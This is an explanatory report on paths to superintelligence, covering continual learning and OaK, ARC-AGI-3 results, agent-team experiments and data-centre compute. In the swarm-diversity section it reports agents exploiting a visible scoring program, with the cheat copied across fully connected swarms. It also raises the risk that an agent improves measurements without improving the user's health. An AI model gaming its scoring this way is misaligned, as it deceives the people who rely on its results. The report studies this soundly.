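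DeepMind's thought experiment about a model trained only on science from before Newton is less decisive than it seems, because no single person from that time would have arrived at general relativity either. Developing the theory took many people several centuries, with new instruments and experiments. A fair test would let a large group of AI agents make measurements and build on each other's results, then check whether they developed ideas such as universal gravitation. Nobody has run such a test on that scale. Even a successful one might not settle Lerchner's premise about experience, which is philosophical.

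If the barrier is real, it may limit the speed of progress more than its final level, because AI systems would have to check each new concept by experiment. Genewein and colleagues also point out that many human-level systems working together could outperform human organisations even if no single system could cross the barrier.

### Brooks's list and situation perception

Brooks guessed in 2018 that human-level AI would take hundreds of years. Later in the same series he set four goals for researchers: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language understanding of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. AI has clearly met the language goal. Object recognition is close, since a classifier added to V-JEPA 2's encoder chose the right label for 85% of the photographs in a standard test with 1,000 categories. Dexterity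 is far behind, since a six-year-old can move a cup across a table almost every time. Social understanding is harder to judge. In a 2024 study by Michal Kosinski, GPT-4 solved 75% of written puzzles about people with false beliefs, about as many as six-year-olds do, but solving these puzzles is much easier than understanding other children on a playground.

In *Situation Perception*, Yuan and Chua (2026) argue that a superintelligence must be able to build, revise and act within internal simulations of possible worlds. Their three proposed tests are whether a system can predict where a dropped apple will go, work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it, and understand that someone who didn't see an object move will look for it in the old place. They report no experiments, but they also give five criteria, more formal than the tests, that can be compared with what the robot models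 do.

| Criterion | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Keep track of hidden or changed objects | Partly met. Larger RoboJEPA models preserve objects better, but can refer directly only to the last eight steps. |
| Predict what an action will cause | Met for simple arm movements |
| Compare imagined futures before acting | Met over short periods |
| Compress long experience into reusable lessons | Not met |
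| Use prediction errors to correct the model during use | Partly met. The robots replan after every movement, but their weights do not change. |

Language agents do somewhat better on the fourth criterion because they can keep written notes. The robots have no equivalent, so a robot that has dropped a hundred cups plans its next attempt with the same world model it used for the first.

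## Sutton and Silver's proposals: learning that continues after deployment

Developers normally freeze an AI model's weights before releasing it, so nothing it does for its users changes what it has learned. It can use new information only through its context, which is the text and other data it can read at once. A system with continual learning would keep improving from experience after deployment without losing earlier skills.

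The best-known advocates of this approach are Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who won the 2024 Turing Award, and his former student David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero. To pursue it, Sutton founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, and Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence. Silver's company plans to build a system that will discover all its knowledge through its own experience, without pretraining, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, which Huang and Lin wrote for Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company.

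### Learning from a stream of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that imitating people cannot produce superhuman ability in many important fields, because human data does not contain the theorems and technologies nobody has discovered yet. An agent that learns by acting produces better data as it improves. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians and generated 100 million more.

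They expect such agents to differ from chatbots in four ways:

- They will live in one long stream of experience, perhaps lasting years, and carry what they learn from one task to the next.
- They will act on the world directly, for example by running code or operating a telescope.
- Their rewards will come from measured results instead of human opinions about what should work.
- They will plan with a world model, which they will correct whenever its predictions fail.

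Silver and Sutton's most distinctive argument is that rewards should come from the results of an agent's actions rather than from experts' predictions of those results. An expert who rates a cake recipe before anyone eats the cake is guessing. If experts always judge in advance, the agent can never discover a good recipe that they underrate. Silver and Sutton propose a separate network that turns measurements into a reward suited to the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, then change the mixture if the user is dissatisfied. An agent could still learn to improve the measurements without improving the user's health, and complaints would correct this only after the user noticed.

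### The big world argument

Sutton and Javed also make a more general argument, the big world hypothesis, in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. The world is far more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains other agents with equally complex minds. An agent can therefore never store a complete and accurate model of the world. It has to use an approximation, and the best approximation depends on where the agent is.

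Suppose the world contains a million kinds of situation and an agent has room to handle 1,000 of them well. If its developers choose the 1,000 in advance, it is prepared for 0.1% of the kinds it might meet. An agent that keeps learning after deployment can drop the kinds it no longer needs and learn to handle the ones it meets now.

Sutton therefore calls reliance on synthetic data a big mistake, because any simulation is tiny compared with the world. Javed adds that people still have to decide which synthetic data is worth having. His example is a drone that steers by echoes. To train it in simulation, engineers would first have to work out much of the problem themselves, but the drone could learn from its own flights.

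Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) state the big world hypothesis mathematically in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. Their agent is part of the computation that makes up its world, so the world has more capacity than the agent, however large the agent becomes. They prove that such an agent performs below its potential if it stops learning. The proof depends on their choice of goal, which rewards the agent for finding behaviour that it can predict only by continuing to learn. It doesn't show that an agent with a more ordinary goal, such as running a factory, would fail without continual learning.

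The big world argument also doesn't specify how an agent should adapt. Silver and Sutton write that an agent may learn by changing its weights or by using feedback in its context. Much of the disagreement about continual learning is over whether using feedback in context is enough.

### How OaK works

Sutton's design for a continually learning agent is called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as "walk to the door". Knowledge is what the agent has learned about where each option leads. Data Party THU, in *Can the OaK Architecture Unlock General AI?*, lists eight processes that run at the same time:

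1. Learn which actions bring the most reward, and how much future reward to expect from each situation.
2. Build new features (things the agent can detect about its situation) out of existing ones.
3. Rank the features by how useful they are.
4. For each highly ranked feature, set a subproblem of bringing that feature about.
5. Learn an option that solves the subproblem.
6. Learn a model that predicts the result of following the option.
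7. Plan with these models.
8. Keep track of how useful everything is, and remove what is not.

Sutton compares this to a baby playing with toys. The baby hears a rattle, wants to make the sound again, and works out how, without needing anyone to supply the subproblem.

To stop the agent from pursuing a feature at any price, each subproblem has the objective

E[R₀ + … + R_T₋₁ + κ × φ(S_T) + V(S_T)]

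where E is the expected value, the R terms are the ordinary rewards along the way, φ(S_T) is the strength of the feature when the option stops, κ is the size of the bonus for achieving it, and V(S_T) is the future reward the agent expects from there. Suppose the feature is "holding a cup", the bonus is 4, and the expected future reward is 2 in every case. Grabbing the cup and breaking a glass on the way costs 5, so the total is −5 + 4 + 2 = 1. Reaching around the glass costs 1 and gives 5. Doing nothing gives 2. The agent learns to reach around the glass, and would rather do nothing than break it.

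Sutton counts two parts of the design as unsolved: reliable continual learning in deep networks, which all the learning steps depend on, and step 2, generating new features from old ones. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that in this MIT lecture he said of reliable continual learning, "we don't have it yet", and gave this as the main reason he could not show OaK working at large scale. He still thinks the core of a general agent might fit in about five pages of code.

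The published evidence for OaK is small in scale. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested steps 4 to 7 in a simulated grid of four rooms. The subproblems produced options that were more useful for planning than the alternatives, but the researchers ran the steps one after another. They called the idea of building subproblems around features the most novel and most unproved part.

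Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC learns a model of its world and then plans with it, which contradicts Sutton's further claim that no AI system does both. Javed makes the narrower and more defensible claim that no current system does this with abstractions it discovered for itself.

### Forgetting, loss of plasticity and credit

A small example shows why a network cannot simply keep training on whatever it meets. Suppose a robot decides how hard to grip a cup, in newtons, by adding two weights. It uses w₁ for every cup and adds w₂ only if the cup is paper. From china cups it has learned that w₁ = 10, and w₂ is still 0. It then meets several paper cups in a row, which need a grip of 4. Its prediction of 10 is too high by 6, and ordinary training lowers both weights equally:

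w₁ = 10 − 3 = 7

w₂ = 0 − 3 = −3

The grip for paper cups is now correct, at 7 − 3 = 4. But the grip for china cups has fallen from 10 to 7, even though the robot saw no evidence that 10 was wrong, and it now drops them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Training on a mixture of cups would solve the problem, because mistakes with china cups would push w₁ back to 10. Developers can mix their data before training, but a deployed agent has to learn from events in the order they happen. Sutton proposes giving each weight its own step size, which sets how far one error can move it. If w₁ had a step size of 0.02 and w₂ had 0.98, the same error would leave w₁ at 9.88 and move w₂ to −5.88. The robot could then hold both kinds of cup. It would also have to learn the right step sizes, which is harder with a trillion weights than with two.

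A network that trains for a long time can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. One cause is dormant units. Many networks use units that output zero when their input is negative. If training makes a unit's input negative for every example, small changes to its weights don't affect its output, so the algorithm gets no signal to revive it. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) proposes continual backpropagation, which is ordinary backpropagation that also resets a tiny proportion of little-used units to random values at each step.

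An agent that acts over months must also work out which of its past actions deserves credit or blame. Suppose a robot leaves a cup near the edge of a shelf. Later someone slams a door and the cup falls, which gives a reward of −1. A standard method called temporal-difference learning updates the value V of each situation s using the reward r and the value of the next situation, s′:

new V(s) = V(s) + α × [r + V(s′) − V(s)]

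Suppose the step size α is 0.5 and all values start at 0. The first accident lowers the value of "door slams, cup near edge" to −0.5 but leaves "cup near edge" at 0. The second accident lowers "cup near edge" to −0.25. In this simple version, blame moves back one step per accident, so a mistake made a thousand steps earlier would receive no blame for about a thousand accidents. Other versions spread blame across many earlier steps after a single accident, but they also blame many harmless actions. Options help by treating a whole activity, such as putting away the dishes, as one step.

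### Changing the weights during use

Continual backpropagation has done well in tests designed to make a network lose plasticity, its ability to learn new things. In one, a network learns to tell five classes of picture apart, then ten, and so on up to 100. Researchers compare its accuracy at each stage with that of a network trained from scratch on the same classes. Lecture slides from McGill University (2026) rank continual backpropagation first, ahead of two simpler remedies, with ordinary backpropagation last. This is good evidence about plasticity, but the test doesn't measure forgetting, because the network keeps training on the old classes along with the new ones.

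Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable", but he and Javed have yet to demonstrate this in a large model. Javed doesn't think their algorithms could simply be added to an existing language model. He thinks a new model would have to use them from the start, so that it learned how to learn along with everything else. Google researchers took a different approach in 2025 with Nested Learning, which treats a model as a set of parts that update at different speeds. The fast parts can absorb new information while the slow ones preserve old knowledge.

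In *Towards Continuous Intelligence Growth*, Lin, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a system that changes its weights while in use. A small image generator with up to 7 billion parameters produces a picture, and a frozen language model checks it against the request. For "a green banana", it checks for a banana and for the colour green. If the picture fails, the generator tries again, up to five times. The system then trains the generator to prefer the successful picture to the failed ones, and saves the best examples for later practice to reduce forgetting. The generator improved on all three benchmarks, but it had trained on the benchmarks' requests as it went through them. The experiment also lasted only a single pass, so it provides little evidence about learning over months.

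Some commercial products already update their models' weights using data from users. Javed gives the example of Cursor, whose coding tool suggests the next piece of a program. As he understands it, Cursor collects data from many users and uses the whole batch for one update, which avoids forgetting in the same way as a mixture of cups. But a single user can't teach the model anything specific, because everyone's data goes into the same update.

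Individual learning would require more hardware. An agent that trained on everything it read would need about three times as much compute as one that only ran the model. Memory could be a bigger problem. At one byte per weight, a trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte, so separate copies for a million users would take up a million terabytes. Lin and colleagues reduce the memory needed by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an add-on of a typical size has 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the table's 16.8 million. Smaller add-ons have less room for new knowledge.

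Sutton and Javed are aiming for a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Javed says this is impossible today, since just storing that many parameters in current memory chips would probably use more than that.

### Substitutes that leave the weights alone

Most developers instead give a frozen model better access to its past. They can keep its full history in the context, replace older parts with a summary (called compaction), or let the model write notes or search stored records. They can also retrain the model periodically.

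Context space limits the simplest method, which is to keep everything in the context. Epoch AI puts a person's working day at 240,000 tokens, so a context of a million tokens would hold about four days, and a working year comes to some 60 million tokens. Summaries and notes can cover a longer period, but only if the model records what will matter later. A searchable record keeps everything, but it helps only if the model searches it when the information is needed.

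Such details can matter a great deal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tripled its score with two settings that let it keep its earlier reasoning and use compaction, without changing its weights. In one game, leading models had solved only the first level under the official conditions, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with these settings.

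### Measuring the gap

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult on ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information, so the 30-point gain came entirely from other abilities. The equal weighting is arbitrary, and a person who could form no new memories would lose much more than a tenth of their usefulness in most jobs.

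ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system learns over a much shorter period. It consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from near zero to the maximum within 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. The models often saw correctly what one action did but misunderstood how the game worked. The later results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Under the standard conditions, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, while the other conditions also let it keep its earlier reasoning.

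| Model | With its own notes | With its earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Memory helped GPT-6 Astra more than extra thinking did. With notes alone, raising its reasoning effort from none to the maximum increased its score from 35.2% to 62.7%. Keeping its earlier reasoning increased the score to 96.7% even at the lowest setting. At the maximum setting, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In its notes, it used its own algebra-like shorthand to record where objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make next.

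Much smaller systems can use the same approach. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an agent that scored 75.56% on a public leaderboard using one graphics card for nine hours. The agent tests a guess about the rules with a few moves, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful programs in files, without changing any weights in response to the test games.

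These results refute the claim that a system with frozen weights cannot learn an unfamiliar task efficiently. They are much weaker evidence that such a system could learn a profession. The people who took the test attempted about nine games in 90 minutes, and ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

### Whether continual learning is indispensable

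Sutton thinks language models are a dead end for superintelligence. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he rejected the suggestion that they could provide a starting point for learning from experience, arguing that nothing in next-word prediction defines what makes an action good. Pretraining alone does lack such a standard, but reinforcement learning supplies one, and with it, models first trained on human text have since solved problems that people could not.

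*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* agrees that continual learning is important but argues that a whole system can learn continually even if its language model never changes. The ARC-AGI-3 results support this for short tasks. For longer tasks, a developer could combine the substitutes for continual learning. If the developer retrained its model every three months, notes and records would have to cover only about 15 million tokens of an agent's work between updates. The developer would also need permission to train on that work and a way to tell which parts were worth learning.

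The best argument for changing weights comes from skills that are hard to put into words. Javed describes people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can relearn by watching their feet, and no set of notes could replace that practice. A scientist's judgement about which experiments are promising may also depend on practice that notes can't replace, although nobody has tested whether an AI with good records would lack that judgement.

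Sutton acknowledges that freezing also helps developers keep a language model's knowledge correct, because they can check it and then prevent any further change. An agent that rewrites its own weights would need another way to avoid drifting into error, and he calls finding one his company's biggest ambition.

A superintelligence therefore seems likely to need to learn after deployment, but it is much less certain that it would have to change its weights to do so. Notes are also easier to share, because any other agent can read them. Combining the weights of two copies that have learned different things risks the same interference that made the robot drop its china cups.

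## Experiments with teams of AI agents

Even if the best AI that researchers could build were only as capable as a human expert, a company with enough chips could run a million copies of it. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would fall short of ASI. Such a group would be a collective superintelligence, exceeding human ability even though no single member does.

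### From copies to a collective

DeepMind argues that because a trained system is easy to copy, more computing power means more workers. The copies can also share their records and exchange information much faster than people can. Human organisations need layers of managers partly because one person can talk to only a few others, but an AI chief executive could in principle talk to every employee. But 1,000 reports of 1,000 tokens each would fill a million-token context, so a very large team would still need summaries or some middle managers.

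A collective could use its members in several ways:

- **More copies.** Identical agents work on separate pieces of a task, or make separate attempts at the whole of it.
- **Specialists.** A developer trains one copy in a particular field, then duplicates it to meet demand.
- **Managers or markets.** A central agent assigns and checks the work, or agents bid for tasks and prices direct them to where they are most useful.

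*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) compares teams of agents to firms, which benefit from growth at first but later lose efficiency.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, sets a limit on how much faster a team can finish a fixed task:

speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p/N]

where p is the share of the work that can proceed in parallel and N is the number of agents. Suppose a task takes one agent 100 hours and 90% of it can be done in parallel. A thousand agents would finish the parallel part in about five minutes, but the other ten hours of work still has to happen in sequence:

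1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/1,000) ≈ 9.9

The team is only 9.9 times as fast as one agent, and no number of agents could make it more than 10 times as fast.

This assumes that communication is free. *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower* describes an extension by Neil Gunther, which adds the cost of keeping every worker up to date with every other:

speed-up = N ÷ [1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1)]

σ is the share of work that must happen in sequence, and κ measures how much communication between agents slows the work. The last column below uses an invented κ of 0.0001.

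| Agents | Speed-up, free communication | Speed-up, with communication costs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 5.0 |

With these numbers, a team of about 95 is fastest, and 1,000 agents are slower than ten.

Both formulas describe how quickly a team reaches a given result, but a team may also reach a better one. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates tasks as networks of steps, some of which can start only after others finish. It scores a team both on the share of steps it completes and on the most valuable step it completes. Amdahl's law applies to the first score, but someone looking for the best way to train a model cares mostly about the second.

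If the quality of independent attempts follows a bell curve, the best of 10 attempts will on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 will be 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 will be 3.2 above. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. The team also needs a reliable way to recognise its best attempt.

Teams of agents can also process more text than one model could handle well in a single context, as Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* points out. A fresh context keeps an agent from confusing its part of a project with similar material elsewhere.

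### A controlled comparison

The most careful comparison of teams with single agents comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
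- In a centralised team, a manager divides the task, checks the results and combines them.
- In a decentralised team, all the agents discuss the task with one another until they agree.
- A hybrid team has a manager, but its members can also talk to each other.

Earlier studies often gave teams more computing power than the single agent, so nobody could tell whether teamwork or extra computation explained the gains. Kim and colleagues gave the teams and the single agent the same tools, instructions and total budget, which averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. They tested 260 combinations of model, team structure and task across six benchmarks. The percentages in brackets are changes relative to the single agent's success rate.

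| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (company analysis) | 34.9% | Centralised, 63.1% (+81%) | Independent (+57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across websites) | 31.8% | Decentralised, 34.7% (+9%) | Independent (−35%) |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Decentralised, 66.4% (+6%) | Independent (−11%) |
| Terminal-Bench (computer administration) | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+2%) | Centralised (−19%) |
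| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2%) | Independent (−15%) |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39%) | Independent (−70%) |

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but the results varied widely between tasks. In the finance test, one agent could study a company's official filings while another read the news and a third looked at its operations. A single agent had to do this work one step at a time and ran out of budget before it had looked at enough sources.

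Making an object in Minecraft does not divide up in this way. To make a stone wall, an agent working alone looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although a single agent could do either job with almost no effort. The team then used much of its budget on messages.

Teams also spread errors. In an independent team, one agent's mistake goes straight into the combined answer. Kim and colleagues estimated from the agents' transcripts that, compared with a single agent, independent teams multiplied errors by 17.2 and centralised teams, whose managers caught many of the mistakes, by only 4.4. These factors measure the extra work caused by errors. The effect on results was much smaller, with independent teams failing 63% of the tasks and single agents 53%, a ratio of about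 1.2.

More communication also caused failures. Agents in hybrid teams misread messages, received conflicting assignments or lost track of each other's work at a rate of 12.4%, compared with 1.8% in centralised teams.

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because the remaining room for improvement is too small to outweigh the burden of coordination. This is a useful rule of thumb, but the evidence for an exact threshold is weak. WorkBench is an exception, and the term in their formula that combines team size with the single agent's success rate isn't statistically significant once they account for how results from the same benchmark tend to be similar. The formula picked the best structure for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, but it was much less reliable at predicting success rates on a new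 kind of task.

The small budget may matter more. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns of reasoning, while a hybrid team took 44.3. If the trend continued, a team of ten would take about 157 turns. Sharing 4,800 tokens, it would have about 30 tokens per turn, compared with 670 for an agent working alone. The study therefore shows that teams often use a small, fixed budget badly, but a company trying to solve a valuable problem could give every agent a full budget.

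### Time and cost in larger teams

Toby Ord analysed this trade-off in a September 2026 essay, *Swarm Scaling* ("swarm" is a common name for a large team of agents). According to the summary in *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026), a swarm of four agents used about twice as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so the swarm could in theory finish in about half the time.

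Ord found that using ten times as many agents helps only as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. If that rate held, using 1,000 agents would help as much as giving one agent 27 to 125 times as many tokens. Economists have found similar losses in large groups of people, who duplicate work or get in each other's way. Ord had hoped that the losses would be greater for AI agents, since this would make a runaway acceleration of AI research less likely, but they don't appear to be.

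Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is more sceptical about experiments of this kind. He argues that adding agents mostly makes the work faster, and that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly or may stop. The swarm of around 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem doesn't refute him, because OpenAI did not report what a much smaller team would have achieved in a longer time. The result therefore doesn't show how much the number of agents contributed.

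Kim and colleagues tested smaller teams, of up to nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while centralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. The best size also depends on whether a developer wants to minimise tokens per agent or total cost. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams of about eight agents used the fewest tokens per agent, but the total cost kept rising with team size.

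### Rebuilding SQLite

Cursor, which makes the coding tool of the same name, has documented a much larger project in Wilson Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. Swarms of agents rebuilt SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without access to the internet, the original code or the tests that Cursor would use to grade their work. Planner agents split the goal into smaller and smaller pieces, and worker agents wrote the code.

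Cursor compared an old method of coordinating swarms of agents with a new one, using the same models. Within four hours, the swarms using the new method passed 73% to 85% of the tests, while those using the old method passed 11% to 77%. All the swarms using the new method eventually passed every test.

The difference was clearest with the model Grok 4.5. Cursor stopped the old swarm before the two-hour mark because it was getting out of control.

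| Grok 4.5 swarm | Old coordination | New coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Clashes between agents' changes to the same file | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Clashes in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Major components of the program | 54 | 9 |

The old swarm saved changes about 70 times as fast as the new one, but most of that activity was probably wasted. Planners with no information about each other had built the same things more than once, including three separate components for SQL, the database's query language. In the new system, planners recorded their design decisions in shared documents, and a neutral agent resolved conflicts between workers. When a file grew too large, another agent split it. The agents also maintained a short guide that every new agent read first. Lin suspects that swarms work well mainly because neither planners nor workers have to keep the whole project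 in context, and that working in parallel matters less.

Good planning also made cheaper models useful as workers. A swarm that used GPT-5.5 for everything cost $10,565. One that used Claude Opus 4.8 as the planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as the worker cost $1,339 and produced results of similar quality.

The comparison is strong evidence that coordination can determine whether a large project succeeds, since the models were the same. It is weaker evidence that the project needed a swarm, because Cursor reported no test scores for a single agent doing the whole job. The models had also very probably seen SQLite's public code in training, so a new design of the same size would have been harder for them.

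People designed Cursor's system, but human design may become less necessary. Mollick (2026), in *The Dot and the Swarm*, had expected that people would need to organise agents carefully, much as they would build a company, but he changed his mind after newer models proved able to organise their own teams. Epoch AI likewise expects developers to train agents to work together instead of assigning them fixed roles.

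### Whether copies are different enough

Genewein and colleagues write that human groups benefit from working in parallel and from the diversity that comes with specialisation. They leave open whether copies of one model, perhaps with different instructions, can also benefit from diversity.

In the bell-curve example, if three-quarters of the variation in the quality of attempts comes from strengths and blind spots that all the copies share, and only a quarter differs from one copy to another, the spread between copies is half as wide as between unrelated attempts. The best of 1,000 copies will then be about 1.6 standard deviations above average, which is no better than the best of 12 unrelated attempts.

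Copies can also become more alike as they work. *Full Visibility Makes Agent Swarms Converge Prematurely* (Bakker, 2026) tested swarms of 32 coding agents on a hard optimisation problem, varying only how many others each agent could see. When every agent could see all the others, most soon copied the same program, although it was only slightly better than the alternatives, and progress stalled. Agents that could see only three or six others kept pursuing different approaches for longer. After the fully connected swarms stalled, the sparsely connected ones improved 5 to 16 times as much as they did on a hidden test.

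Cheating also spread through the fully connected swarms. Once one agent found a way to exploit the visible scoring program, nearly all the others copied it, and more than 90% of the late gains disappeared on the hidden test. This happened in all four fully connected runs but only one of 13 runs with sparse networks. Each condition had only three or four runs, but a smaller experiment with another model and problem showed the same pattern. Agents searching for new ideas may therefore do better if they share less, which qualifies DeepMind's expectation that a collective will benefit from sharing everything at high speed.

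Agents that work separately can also find different things from agents that coordinate. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model to compare agents that searched software for security flaws independently with a swarm that coordinated its search. The independent agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, and the swarm found 266 using 27 million. About half of the swarm's flaws were in parts of the software that the independent agents had no instructions to search. In the parts that both methods covered, they found about the same number of flaws per token. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so the independent agents apparently found nine that the much larger swarm missed.

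Kim and colleagues tried to add diversity by mixing different models on the web-browsing test, with little success. Centralised teams of mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members. But many of the mixed teams combined strong models with weak ones, so the test doesn't show how well different but equally good models could do together. Cursor had better results from varying its reviewers. Some saw a worker's full record, others saw only the finished code, and some used different models. No single kind of reviewer caught everything, but together they caught more.

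### Team size and DeepMind's test

Almost all these experiments used tasks that agents can complete on a computer within hours and that a program can score. The tasks cover software, web research, financial analysis, optimisation and a simple planning game. Controlled comparisons have used at most a few dozen agents. Nobody has run a controlled comparison on a problem that would occupy a research field for ten years, or on work that depends on laboratories or on negotiating with people.

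Ord's result still allows a rough calculation for DeepMind's test, in which an ASI has to do in one year what 20,000 experts do in ten. If four agents do the work of two, a team's output grows with the square root of its size. If this holds for both people and AI at any team size, the 20,000 experts get as much done as about 141 people who lose nothing to coordination. The ASI has to work ten times as fast, so it must match the output of about 1,414 such people.

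At human speed: 1,414² ≈ 2 million copies

At fifty times human speed: (1,414 ÷ 50)² ≈ 800 copies

If work could be divided perfectly, passing the same test would take 200,000 copies at human speed or 4,000 at fifty times human speed. Coordination losses multiply the number of slow copies needed by ten but cut the number of fast copies needed to a fifth, because a small, fast team loses much less to coordination than the 20,000 experts it has to beat.

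## Colossus 2 and Horinger: chips, power and money

Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOP per second was probably enough to match a human brain. If each copy of an expert-level system needs that much, running two million copies at human speed would take about two million H100 chips. No single data centre has that many or the equivalent. The largest that Epoch AI knows of, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the equivalent of 1.1 to 1.5 million H100s. In November 2026, Epoch AI compared it with one of China's largest AI data centres, built in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, by Huawei, the country's biggest developer of AI chips. China has plenty of energy but too few advanced chips, so the comparison helps show which resource limits growth.

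### The two sites

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. The table adds figures from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* and *Huawei Horinger*, two entries in a public directory of data centres. The power figures cover only the computing equipment and exclude the additional power needed for cooling.

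| | Colossus 2 | Horinger |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | About 440,000 Nvidia B200s and B300s | About 105,000 Huawei Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs |
| Computing power, in H100s | 1.11 million | 81,000 |
| Power | 946 megawatts | 170 megawatts |
| Estimated cost | $35.8 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Computing power per megawatt, in H100s | 1,175 | 476 |
| Projected computing power, in H100s | 1.82 million in early 2027 | 141,000 in early 2028 |

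The estimate for Colossus 2 is firmer than the one for Horinger because SpaceX gave chip numbers in an investor filing. Epoch AI checked those numbers against satellite images of the site's cooling equipment and gas turbines.

Huawei has disclosed less, so Cottier and Bye estimated the site's power capacity from its cooling equipment, which has to remove the heat that nearly all of a chip's electricity turns into. They identified the cooling units around four buildings in satellite images and estimated from their type, size and number that the buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Reports suggest that about 76% of the racks in the area are in use, which reduces this to 216 megawatts, or 170 for the three buildings already operating. One sign that buildings were operating was a coloured blur on the cooling fans, which meant that the fans were turning. Cottier and Bye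 then used Epoch AI's own estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were probably inside.

The 90% interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or 3% to 13% of Colossus 2. Colossus 2 may also have grown. The 7% figure uses Epoch AI's August estimate of 1.1 million H100s for that site, but its November figure of 1.5 million would lower Horinger's share to about 5%. The cost estimates for both sites work out at about $38 million per megawatt, so Epoch AI probably calculated them from the power figures, and they are little help in judging which company builds more cheaply.

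### Why abundant power is not enough

Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. It has 3.9 times as many chips, and the average chip is 3.5 times as powerful. It also uses 5.6 times as much electricity and gets 2.5 times as much computation from each watt.

If Huawei raised Horinger's power to Colossus 2's 946 megawatts and kept the same mixture of chips, the site would have the equivalent of about 450,000 H100s, only 40% of Colossus 2's total. It would also need about 630,000 chips, equal to more than two-thirds of all the Ascend 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026. If Huawei could instead use Nvidia's chips at the present 170 megawatts, Horinger would have the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s. To match Colossus 2, Huawei would need more power and either far more chips or much better ones.

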